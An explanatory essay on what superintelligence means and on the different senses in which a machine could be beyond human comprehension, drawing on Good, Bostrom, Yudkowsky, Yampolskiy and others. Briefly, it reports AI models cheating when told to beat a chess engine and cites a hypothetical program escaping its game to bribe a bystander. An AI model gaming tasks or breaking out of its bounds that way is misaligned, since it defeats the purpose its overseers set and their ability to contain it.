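# Superintelligent machines beyond human comprehension: what the idea means and how such machines might be built

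## What superintelligence means

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans in virtually all intellectual tasks. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have written about the idea since the 1960s. Many of the largest AI organisations now hope that within a decade or so they will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a single human across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence might follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, compared the change such machines would bring to the rise of human life on Earth.

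Some writers on superintelligence expect machines that not only perform very well but also think in ways no human could follow, however patient. The second claim needs its own support, because a machine might outperform every expert and still explain its reasoning clearly enough for a student to check, while a machine that is not especially clever might baffle everyone.

### How writers have defined it

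In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to design better ones, in what he called an intelligence explosion. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes his remark that the computers of the day were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but less imaginative. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore need imagination as well as speed.

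The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from dealing with other people and judging wisely to doing original science. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not meet this definition. They can do things that no individual can, but they are bad at many things that one person can do easily, such as holding a real-time conversation.

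Most people now use Bostrom's later wording, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a superintelligence as any mind whose thinking is far better than that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" means that it need not be better in every domain. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives the example of a hypothetical machine that qualifies by beating humans in 17 domains out of 20. The paper excludes systems that far exceed people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and calls them "savants".

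The most extravagant version comes from Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War*. De Garis, who was then building artificial brains at Xiamen University in China, coined "artilect" (short for "artificial intellect") to mean a machine with "mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level". He expected humanity to split over whether to build artilects, and the dispute to end in a war that would kill billions.

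*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, offers a more sober definition that addresses a problem older ones overlook. The standard "better than humans" keeps changing, because humans can do more with better tools. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and giving it the task. The paper therefore limits the humans to the technology of 2010. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as, at a minimum, a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that technology. The system should also be at least about ten times faster. If 20,000 experts put in 200,000 years of labour over a decade, for example, it would have to beat their result within about a year. It would have to do this across virtually all fields, which rules out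 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go.

These definitions all concern results, and none requires that humans fail to understand how the machine achieves them. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) uses "super-intelligence" for anything above the human level and "hyper-intelligent" for something "incomprehensibly more intelligent than humans". Most of the literature has no separate word for the second idea, and it is easy to shift from the first meaning to the second without noticing.

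### Whether a person with enough time could follow

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms, and they differ a good deal in how far a patient human could keep up.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a human mind copied into a computer and run a million times faster, which could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years, so the figure is about right. If the machine kept a log, any page would read like a clever person's notes, but one reader would need nine centuries of reading day and night to get through a single day's log. A thousand readers could finish in eleven months, though each would have seen only a thousandth of it. This is a real loss of oversight, but more time or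 more readers would repair it.

Hutter describes how outsiders might lose the ability to follow a whole society of superintelligent minds running inside computers. For a while, they could record what goes on and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would not keep up either. He also argues from information theory that a society short of memory has a strong reason to compress its data, and that perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. But an outsider who had the program for unpacking the data could recover the original, so compression hides thoughts without making them harder to understand.

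A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, notes that this form does best on work that divides into parts. Looking up a fact on the internet, its example, doesn't divide well. Ten people searching side by side find the fact only slightly sooner than one, while one person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner. If the members of the collective think roughly as people do, a person could follow any one member's thinking and read any message between them. The whole might still be beyond any individual's understanding, much as no single engineer knows everything that goes into an airliner.

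Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Such a system could carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, whatever its speed. He explains this by comparison with other animals. A chimpanzee will not follow a calculus lecture, however slowly it is given. If a machine were as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, replaying its thoughts slowly would not help us follow them. The comparison shows what such a gap would be like, but leaves open whether anything could be above us in the way that we are above chimpanzees, who have no language in which to follow a lecture.

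*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposes holding a machine to human level by restricting its memory, clock speed and electricity, but concedes that such a machine might match a human in speed and still be qualitatively superintelligent. Bostrom argues that each of the three forms of superintelligence could in time produce the others. For example, a fast but humanlike mind could spend a thousand years designing a better one, so a machine that people can understand at first might not remain understandable.

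### What digital minds gain and what still binds them

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, and all six grow with computing power:

- They take in and put out information faster. A current language model reads several books in seconds.
- More computing power speeds up their internal processing, either by running the steps sooner or by running more of them side by side.
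- Their working memory can be far larger than a person's, and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- They can move from one computer to another, possibly while running.
- Engineers can copy them exactly, memories included, and can pause, restore or multiply the copies at will.
- Copies can pool what they learn, down to the raw numerical adjustments that training makes.

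According to the summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 5*, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can signal to each other about two million times faster.

The same DeepMind paper also states that superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Physics limits how fast signals travel, how much information fits into a given space and how little energy a computation can use. Experiments on living bodies, economies or the weather must run in real time wherever simulation is too crude to replace them. Building things takes time and materials. Measurements have finite precision, so some ignorance always remains. Some problems require impractical amounts of computation in the worst case, though approximate answers often take far less. Logic also sets limits, since no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually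 stop. The paper acknowledges that these limits don't settle concrete questions, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

The advantages listed are more speed, more memory and more copies. They describe speed and collective superintelligence very well but reveal almost nothing about quality superintelligence. The paper addresses this gap with the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, one of its authors. Current systems learn mainly from human writing, so perhaps they can only recombine human concepts. If a modern model were trained on as much text as today, but all of it confined to science from before Newton, it would not have calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to start from. Lerchner and his co-authors think it highly improbable that such a model would reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, a single machine might be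 superhuman only in speed and memory, and everything it thought would be built from ideas that people already have.

That is an intuition about an imagined experiment, and Lerchner's supporting argument depends on the strong premise that computation cannot discover new basic concepts without a being that has experiences. The paper also reports an argument from Neil Lawrence that supports a different conclusion. Humans think a great deal but communicate very slowly, which forces them to reduce the world to coarse abstractions. Machines with fast connections don't have to do this, so they may never learn to form such abstractions, or they may form very different ones that human readers couldn't follow. Genewein and colleagues treat the question as open.

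### Why raw speed proves so little

De Garis's "trillions of trillions" comes from comparing a brain with a hypothetical machine. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with roughly 10^4 connections that signal at up to about 10 bits a second. Multiplying these gives 10^16 bit operations a second. For the machine, de Garis assumed that computer chips would keep shrinking until one atom stored one bit. A hand-held object would then hold about 10^24 bits, and if each could switch in a femtosecond (10^-15 of a second), the device would perform "roughly" 10^40 operations a second. The multiplication actually gives 10^39, but a factor of ten hardly matters here. De Garis's figure of 10^40 is 10^24, or a trillion trillion, times the brain's rate. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10^52 operations a second.

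The inputs are uncertain. De Garis expected devices with one bit per atom by about 2020, but none arrived. Estimates of the brain's processing speed also vary. Bostrom's 1998 paper gives an upper figure of 10^17 operations a second, based on counting connections, and a lower one of 10^14, which the roboticist Hans Moravec derived from the retina. Uncertainties of this size are still small compared with a gap of 10^24.

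Processing power alone does not make a machine intelligent. De Garis partly concedes this. He notes that the supercomputers of his day came close to the brain's processing rate but were "far from being intelligent by human standards", and his conclusion holds only if the artilect can be made intelligent using principles from neuroscience. Bostrom likewise says that superintelligence needs software as well as hardware. The same is true of search programs. According to Genewein and colleagues, giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every serious domain, including chess, and the breakthroughs came from better ways of deciding where to search.

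De Garis's calculation also doesn't show that such machines would be incomprehensible. A machine that only added one to a counter 10^40 times a second would outpace the brain by the full factor he calculates, but it would not be intelligent in any sense and would be easy to understand. De Garis does think that artilects would be too complex to predict, but because he expects engineers to build them by artificial evolution, not because of their speed.

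### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Describing a machine's intelligence as "above" or "beyond" ours assumes that minds can be ranked, which Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, disputes in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, and that nobody has a measure that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly therefore considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. He also argues that design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical feat, although machines as a class do. He expects AI to produce "extra-human" minds,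 which differ from ours without ranking above them.

The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave two answers in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. The first is that a machine could exceed humans on every dimension that matters, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. This is sound and needs no common scale, just as a student who beats another in every subject ranks higher however French is weighed against physics. Russell's second answer is that a machine could be superior without exceeding humans on every dimension. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive because humans allow them to.

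The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related complaint in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker compares "superintelligence" to "superpower". He argues that anyone can imagine Superman, but that flight, strength and X-ray vision do not come from one underlying ability, and no amount of steroids would produce them. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, replies that a 19th-century sceptic could have said the same of a single device that plays music, orders food and does difficult sums. He would call a machine superintelligent if it surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. This is a good test of quality, but it does not test whether a machine is beyond human comprehension, since other people learned to follow von Neumann's work.

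The objection that intelligence has many dimensions therefore does not show that superintelligence is impossible or meaningless. Kelly's bet on trade-offs remains an empirical question, and the evidence against it has been growing, though it has not settled the matter. Genewein and colleagues report that by late 2026 AI systems had constructed a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI systems had also found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The best systems are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI, let alone ASI.

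Kelly also concedes that a mind could be beyond our understanding, though this would not necessarily make it better than ours. His catalogue of possible minds includes one that runs on a quantum computer and "whose logic is not understandable to us", and he does not rank it above humanity.

### Neural networks

Nearly all of today's leading systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it came through (its "weight"), adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule and passes the answer on. The weights start out more or less random, so the network's first outputs are useless. During training, the network gets an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and makes a prediction. The training program measures the error, and a procedure called backpropagation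 works backwards through the network to calculate whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced it. The program adjusts all the weights slightly, then repeats the process with the next example. Developers usually then train the network further by rewarding it for good answers or completed tasks. In 1998 Bostrom thought backpropagation worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand units; the largest models now have trillions of weights. Programmers write the training procedure and choose the layout of the units, but no one chooses the individual weights. Genewein and colleagues write that perhaps the most distinctive feature of artificial intelligence is that people have its complete code. For a neural network, most of that code is a very long list of numbers, and people can have the whole list without knowing what the numbers do.

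## Four ways a machine can be beyond human understanding

Not knowing what a neural network's weights do is only one way of failing to understand a machine. A chess player may be unable to guess a program's next move. A loan applicant may receive a ten-thousand-page account of why a bank's program rejected her. It is easy to call all three machines "incomprehensible" and then to treat evidence about one as evidence about another. Four conditions are worth keeping apart:

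- The mechanism is opaque. The machine works, but people cannot say how its parts produce what it does.
- The next action is unpredictable. People cannot say in advance what the machine will do, whether or not they know how it works.
- No accurate explanation is easy enough to follow. Every account of why the machine did something is either wrong somewhere or too long or complicated for its readers.
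- The machine uses concepts that humans cannot form. No teacher and no amount of time would give a human mind these ideas, a limit that philosophers call cognitive closure.

If a machine's reasons depended on concepts that humans cannot form, humans could not follow any accurate explanation of those reasons. But an explanation can also be impossible to follow when humans have every concept it uses. A proof with ten billion steps is too long for anyone to follow, even if each step uses only ideas that a schoolchild understands.

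Philosophers of science have mostly studied opacity in computer simulations. Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know every element of it that matters to whether its result deserves belief. Today's language models are opaque in this sense, because neither users nor engineers can survey in real time the steps that lead to a model's output (Crooked Timber, *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs*, 2026). Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021) argues that Humphreys's definition is too narrow. Neural networks suggest why, since an engineer with unlimited patience could go through every weight and multiplication, and so know all the elements, but still not know why the network works.

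### In practice or in principle, for one person or for everyone

Each condition can hold in practice or in principle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about superintelligence since the 1990s, distinguished two uses of the word "impossible" in a passage that *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes. Sometimes the word means that someone has proved a thing impossible from stated axioms, and sometimes it means only "I can't see any way to do that." Humphreys made a similar distinction between kinds of opacity, which *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* examines. A process is "essentially" opaque to people if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. With other opaque processes, people just don't know all those elements yet.

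Claims of impossibility in principle are often weaker than they sound. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, supports the unpredictability of AI with two general results about programs. The first is Rice's theorem. Yampolskiy states it as ruling out any method for deciding whether a program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour, but it rules out only a single method that works for every program. People can still establish the behaviour of many individual programs, including some very capable ones. The second is Stephen Wolfram's "computational irreducibility", the idea that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. This means that people can't predict those programs by thinking alone, but they can still predict them by running a copy. For example, a chess engine that uses one processor thread and examines a fixed number of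 positions will make the same moves on a second computer, so anyone with a copy can write down its reply in advance without understanding anything about it.

Pinball involves only a ball, some disks and a slope, but it has a firmer limit on prediction. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the uncertainty about where the ball is grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. An atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre across, and multiplying that by 5^12, or about 244 million, gives roughly 2.4 centimetres. No one can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict the thirteenth bounce.

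*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that the causes of opacity can depend on who is trying to understand the program, and refers to three kinds of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell described. Companies keep some programs secret, most people cannot read code, and trained programs work in ways that do not match human reasoning. Only the third problem remains for an employee who can program and has full access.

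A community can also understand something that no single member understands. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Damien Sullivan remarks that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. But each part of the aircraft has an engineer who understands it, and the engineers can talk to one another. A machine is beyond a whole research community's understanding only if the community could not understand it by dividing the work in this way.

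*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters together choose one move a day against AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. Its author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the humans won one. No one has tried this. If the author is right, the entire chess world can't predict AlphaZero's moves, because a team that could predict them could play them itself.

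Each of the four conditions can hold in practice or in principle, and for one person or for everyone, so "beyond human understanding" can mean sixteen different things.

### Checking a result is something else

All sixteen differ from being unable to check a result. If an opaque machine finds two numbers that multiply to give a certain 200-digit number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. Software can also confirm a proof line by line, even if no mathematician yet understands its main idea.

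People can also understand a process completely but have no good way to check its output. A person can understand every line of a ten-line program that counts the prime numbers below 10^20, but no one could confirm its answer by hand. Similarly, a bank finds out whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but never whether those it rejected would have. This would be true even if a human loan officer with a one-page rulebook made the decisions.

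### Yampolskiy's two definitions

Yampolskiy (2019) names two supposed limits on explanation in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. "Unexplainability" means that no explanation of certain decisions by an intelligent system can be "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". "Incomprehensibility" means that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

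His main example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgage applications based on a hundred facts about the applicant. One possible explanation of a decision lists all the facts and all the network's weights. Even a network with a single layer of 50 units between its inputs and its output, which is tiny by current standards, has 100 × 50 connections into the layer and 50 out of it, so the applicant would receive 5,050 weights. This explanation is accurate, but it is just a copy of the network. Another explanation names only the one or two facts that mattered most. The applicant can understand that, but it leaves out at least 98 facts that also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

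The example depends on counting an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. Suppose the bank reruns the network with one input changed and tells the applicant that it would have approved her if her debts had been £3,000 lower. That statement is short, exactly true and probably what she wanted to know. It leaves out how the network weighs a hundred facts, so Yampolskiy would not accept it as a full explanation. He would be right if the person asking were looking for hidden bias or a dangerous fault. So whether the mortgage decision is unexplainable depends on what the explanation is for.

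An explanation can also be too long to understand, even when every step is simple. Yampolskiy suggests that a chess program might justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. The opponent replies 11 times before checkmate, so even with only three legal replies each time, a complete justification would have to cover 3^11, or 177,147, lines of play. A beginner could follow any one of them. Yampolskiy also notes that any neural network could in principle be converted into a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand.

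Yampolskiy presents unexplainability and incomprehensibility as two complementary results. Read literally, however, the definitions say the same thing. Take one decision, and let A(e) mean that e is a 100% accurate explanation of it and C(e) that e is comprehensible. The decision is unexplainable if no explanation is both:

¬∃e (A(e) ∧ C(e))

It is incomprehensible if every accurate explanation is one that no human can completely understand:

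∀e (A(e) → ¬C(e))

If "comprehensible" means that at least one human can completely understand the explanation, these two formulas are logically equivalent, because "none of the accurate ones is comprehensible" means the same as "all of the accurate ones are incomprehensible." This is a problem for the paper's abstract, which says that advanced AIs could not accurately explain some decisions, and that people would not understand some explanations of the decisions the AIs could explain. Under the literal definitions, any decision an AI can explain has an accurate explanation that is comprehensible, so the decision cannot be incomprehensible.

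The definitions of "unexplainable" and "incomprehensible" differ only if "comprehensible" refers to a different audience in each. If a decision counts as unexplainable when the loan applicant cannot follow any accurate account of it, a statistician might still follow one, so the decision would not be incomprehensible to every human. The audience for an explanation could also include other machines. Yampolskiy says the problem remains when another AI asks for the explanation, because the answer would be either inaccurate or specific to the way the first system encodes its information. If "unexplainable" means that no human or machine could follow an accurate account, every unexplainable decision is incomprehensible to humans, but some decisions incomprehensible to humans might be explainable to another machine. Yampolskiy also remarks that the usefulness of an explanation depends on the person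 trying to understand it, so it makes sense to call a decision unexplainable only to a stated audience.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

Vinge encountered the problem of unpredictability while writing fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopaedia article by Yudkowsky, quotes his account of trying to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge generalised from this experience, reporting that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" because even their most careful extrapolations soon ended in "the unknowable".

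In the 1998 discussion he said, more mildly, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The programmer Hal Finney had argued there that even a huge gap between minds leaves room for some prediction. Butterflies avoid large animals, and this crude model of humans is good enough for their needs because some people try to catch them. People might likewise be able to predict a few simple things about minds far beyond their own.

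Yudkowsky's version is more exact. In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the same moves. So people who played worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, could not predict all its moves. But the programmers did know that it would try to win and that it was good at winning. Yudkowsky calls this state "Vingean uncertainty": as an agent gets smarter, people become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final outcome. He explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

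Chess players have a rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, that puts numbers on this. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a story by Yudkowsky, has a small example. A player needs a rating of 2330 to have 40–60 odds against an International Master rated 2400, and the formula does give 0.40 for a gap of 70 points. The story also explains what a rating does not claim. Nobody supposes that a player's brain contains one number that drives every move. Ratings work because if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first will probably beat the third as well.

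An engine rated 3600 has an 800-point advantage over a human rated 2800, so the exponent is −2 and the engine's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games it should collect about 99 points, for instance from 98 wins and two draws. These ratings are realistic, since TechSpot puts Stockfish at about 3653, nearly 800 points above former world champion Magnus Carlsen's highest rating. The exact gap is uncertain because engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines, but even with a 600-point gap the engine's expected score would be 0.97.

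The moves are much harder to call. YoshaChess' *Oracle* reports that amateurs rated between 1100 and 1900 chose the move that Stockfish considers best only 39% of the time. They were trying to find good moves, not to guess Stockfish's, but for a weaker player these come to much the same thing. If each guess had an independent 39% chance, the chance of getting ten in a row would be about one in 12,000. (Real moves are not independent, since some are obvious recaptures, so this is only a rough guide.)

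Yudkowsky uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show that predicting the result of a game is different from predicting each move. At every turn, a person assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and the person has no idea which it will choose, each gets 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using those probabilities. The person therefore assigns the same odds to each program's moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do far better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the person should suspect that it has found something good, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The person knows the odds on each move, but also knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves because they lead to a win.

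In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport through a city she doesn't know. She can't predict any of the turns, but she is confident that they will arrive because she knows that her friend wants her to catch the flight, knows the roads and can plan a route.

A predictable result with unpredictable steps is not a sign of intelligence, as objections from two readers of the essay show. One pointed out that anyone can predict the temperature of a room with the thermostat set to 20°C, though not when the heating will switch on. The other brought up pinball, where the ball's path is hard to work out but everybody knows that it will end up in the hole at the bottom. The thermostat's switching is hard to predict only because people lack information, such as what the weather will be or how many guests will come. The visitor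 in the car is closer to this case, since a map and a traffic report would let her predict most of the turns. Deep Blue's moves are hard to predict for a different reason. Both chess players can see the whole board, but the weaker one still can't say what the stronger one will do. Only the chess example shows uncertainty that comes from having less ability instead of less information.

### Unknown goals and rules that do not hold

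The figure of 0.99 depends on several conditions that hold in chess but often don't hold elsewhere, such as an even start. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played ten games against Stockfish without its queen and lost only one. Stockfish was far better at chess, but the missing queen mattered more than the difference in skill.

Another is fixed rules. Fortune (2025) reported that when Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told several AI models to beat the chess engine Stockfish, many of them cheated. Someone who had predicted only that the models would try to win would have been right, but might still have been surprised by the cheating.

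The example also depends on the visitor knowing her friend's goal. If she doesn't know whether he wants her to catch the flight, she can infer from his driving skill only that they will end up wherever he wants to go, so she can predict neither the turns nor the destination. Similarly, if nobody knows a superintelligence's aims, people can predict neither its actions nor the outcome, and its greater skill would make it more likely to reach an outcome they had not thought of.

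People can still infer something about a machine when they don't know its goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. If it contained superconducting cables, people could guess that they carried electricity efficiently and that a very capable designer had put them there. People may therefore be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals. But the cables would reveal little about what the machine is for, because electricity is useful for almost any purpose. People can also look at what an agent has achieved before and assume that it will aim for the same again, as long as those results can be described simply. This can mislead them, as when someone who has only ever seen a certain driver go to the airport might not realise that he is a taxi driver who will go anywhere for a fare.

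### Cognitive uncontainability

Being unable to list what a machine might do is more serious than being unable to predict what it will do next. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the chessboard, where it may use strategies he can't imagine, but perfectly containable off the board, because he knows it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

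Yampolskiy (2020), in *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence*, treats cognitive uncontainability as another name for the impossibility of predicting a smarter system's actions. Yudkowsky's idea is broader, because greater intelligence is the classic cause of uncontainability but not the only one. A program less competent than people might still surprise them constantly by searching through possibilities that they handle badly.

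It can also be absent when a machine is smarter. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy, and both can see everything that might happen. Yudkowsky adds that this is true only while the machine has to stay inside the game, because every game takes place in a much more complicated world. In his fanciful example, a program uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

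Yudkowsky also describes a strong form, in which the agent wins by using facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it. For example, people in the 11th century would have understood cooling a house by running river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't have understood a sketch of an air conditioner, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work.

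This describes a large gap in knowledge well, but it does not show that any concept is out of human reach. Patient teaching about gases and heat would have closed the gap, and those people's descendants invented the air conditioner. Vinge's comparison comes closer to a gap that teaching could not close. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of "doggy living", would ever arrive at a human insight, and he uses "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from ours by more than speed. No lesson would help the dog, but the comparison, like Bostrom's with chimpanzees, leaves open whether anything could be that far above humans.

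### Four test cases

The conditions are easier to tell apart when applied to familiar things, only two of which are machines.

| | Is the mechanism opaque? | Is the next action unpredictable? | Is every full explanation too hard to follow? | Does it use concepts humans cannot form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Partly | Yes, for weaker players without a copy | For some moves | Nobody has shown any |
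| Mortgage network with 100 inputs | Yes | Not for the bank, which can run it | Yes, if it must include every input | Nobody has shown any |
| Weather | No, in the main | Yes, beyond a couple of weeks | Yes in every detail, no in outline | No |
| Person recognising a face | Yes, largely | No | Yes, so far | No |

The chess engine is only partly opaque. World Chess' *Chess Stockfish* describes Stockfish as a combination of an efficient search and a neural network that evaluates positions. Programmers wrote the search and can explain it line by line, while the network's weights came from training. Stockfish is strong at chess, but it doesn't analyze every position more deeply than people do. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a case in which the engine recommended a line of play for its extra material, but the material could not be turned into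 a win and the line was a draw.

The mortgage network is almost the reverse of the chess engine. Perhaps nobody can say how its weights combine to favour one applicant over another, but the bank can learn its decision on any application in a fraction of a second. An applicant can't, so for her it is unpredictable as well as opaque. The unpredictability comes from her lack of access and would disappear if the bank let her try out different answers.

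Physicists understand the mechanism of weather well, and forecasters can explain in outline why a storm formed. Long-range forecasts fail because small errors grow, as in pinball, and greater intelligence would not help much. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* observes that even someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would struggle to predict the weather a year ahead any better. The weather also has no goal, so Vingean reasoning can't help predict where it will end up. People can use astronomy and old records to predict some things a year ahead, such as that July in London will be warmer than January.

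A friend can confidently predict that you will recognise your mother when she walks in, yet Yampolskiy notes that most people can't explain how they recognise faces. A post on Crooked Timber (2026) points out that many of our brain processes are inaccessible to us, even though we can track their inputs and outputs. People may not even notice that an explanation is missing. Yampolskiy cites experiments in which patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated often made up reasons for what they had just done. Neuroscientists know a good deal about the brain regions involved in recognising faces, so the process is less opaque to them than to the person doing it, but they can't yet give a complete account of a single act of recognition. An ordinary human ability therefore has an opaque mechanism and no full explanation that anyone can follow, even though it involves no superior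 mind or unfamiliar concepts.

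## Whether there are ideas no human could grasp

Nobody has shown that any machine uses a concept humans cannot form. Some philosophers still think that such concepts must exist and that a differently built mind could have them. If they are right, a quality superintelligence might have ideas that no amount of teaching could make us understand. If they are wrong, people could in principle learn anything such a machine knew, limited only by its speed and the length of its explanations.

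### The argument from other animals

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never enable it to grasp that property or theory. Armadillos, for example, cannot do elementary arithmetic, and presumably no monkey will ever have the concept of an electron. Electrons exist anyway, so a mind can be closed to something real.

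The argument that humans have closed areas too goes roughly like this:

1. Every evolved mind has limits that come from how it is built.
2. Rats, dogs and monkeys cannot form some concepts that humans have.
3. Human minds evolved as well.
4. So there are some concepts that humans cannot form.
5. A mind built differently might be able to form them.

People who believe some ideas are beyond any human mind are sometimes called "mysterians". In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) reject the argument for this view but set out several versions of it. The linguist Noam Chomsky separates "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which they are not. He thinks people do science with a particular set of mental abilities, and that anyone who accepts modern biology has to agree that these abilities have limits. Steven Pinker adds that natural selection tends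 to produce solutions to local problems that use few resources, so it would have been wasteful to give our ancestors the brainpower to understand the whole universe.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for such limits without relying on evolution. He claimed that any finite mind has some built-in structure, which restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". This limitation is called epistemic boundedness, and Fodor thought the idea of a mind without it was incoherent. If he is right, there would also be ideas that a superintelligence couldn't grasp, and they might include some that humans find easy.

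The argument is vague about what counts as a limit. Most people can keep only a few numbers in their heads at once because of how brains are built, but they can get around that limit by writing the numbers down. The fact that human minds evolved implies that they have some limits, but not that there are concepts they can never grasp. If the opening premise said that every evolved mind permanently lacks some concepts, the conclusion would follow, but only because the premise already contains it. Vlerick (2017) similarly argues in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* that biology does constrain science, but that people often jump from there to cognitive closure without showing how.

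The real evidence, then, comes from other animals. Every other species seems to lack some concepts that humans have, so it would be surprising if humans alone could grasp every concept. This inference is reasonable, but it fails if humans differ from other animals in some relevant way.

Pinker's point about cost is weaker because it would also rule out ideas that humans do understand. Boudry and his co-authors imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reasoned that human brains would never understand curved space-time, because no human had travelled near the speed of light or been close to a very massive object. Our brains have hardly changed since then, yet physicists now teach curved space-time to students.

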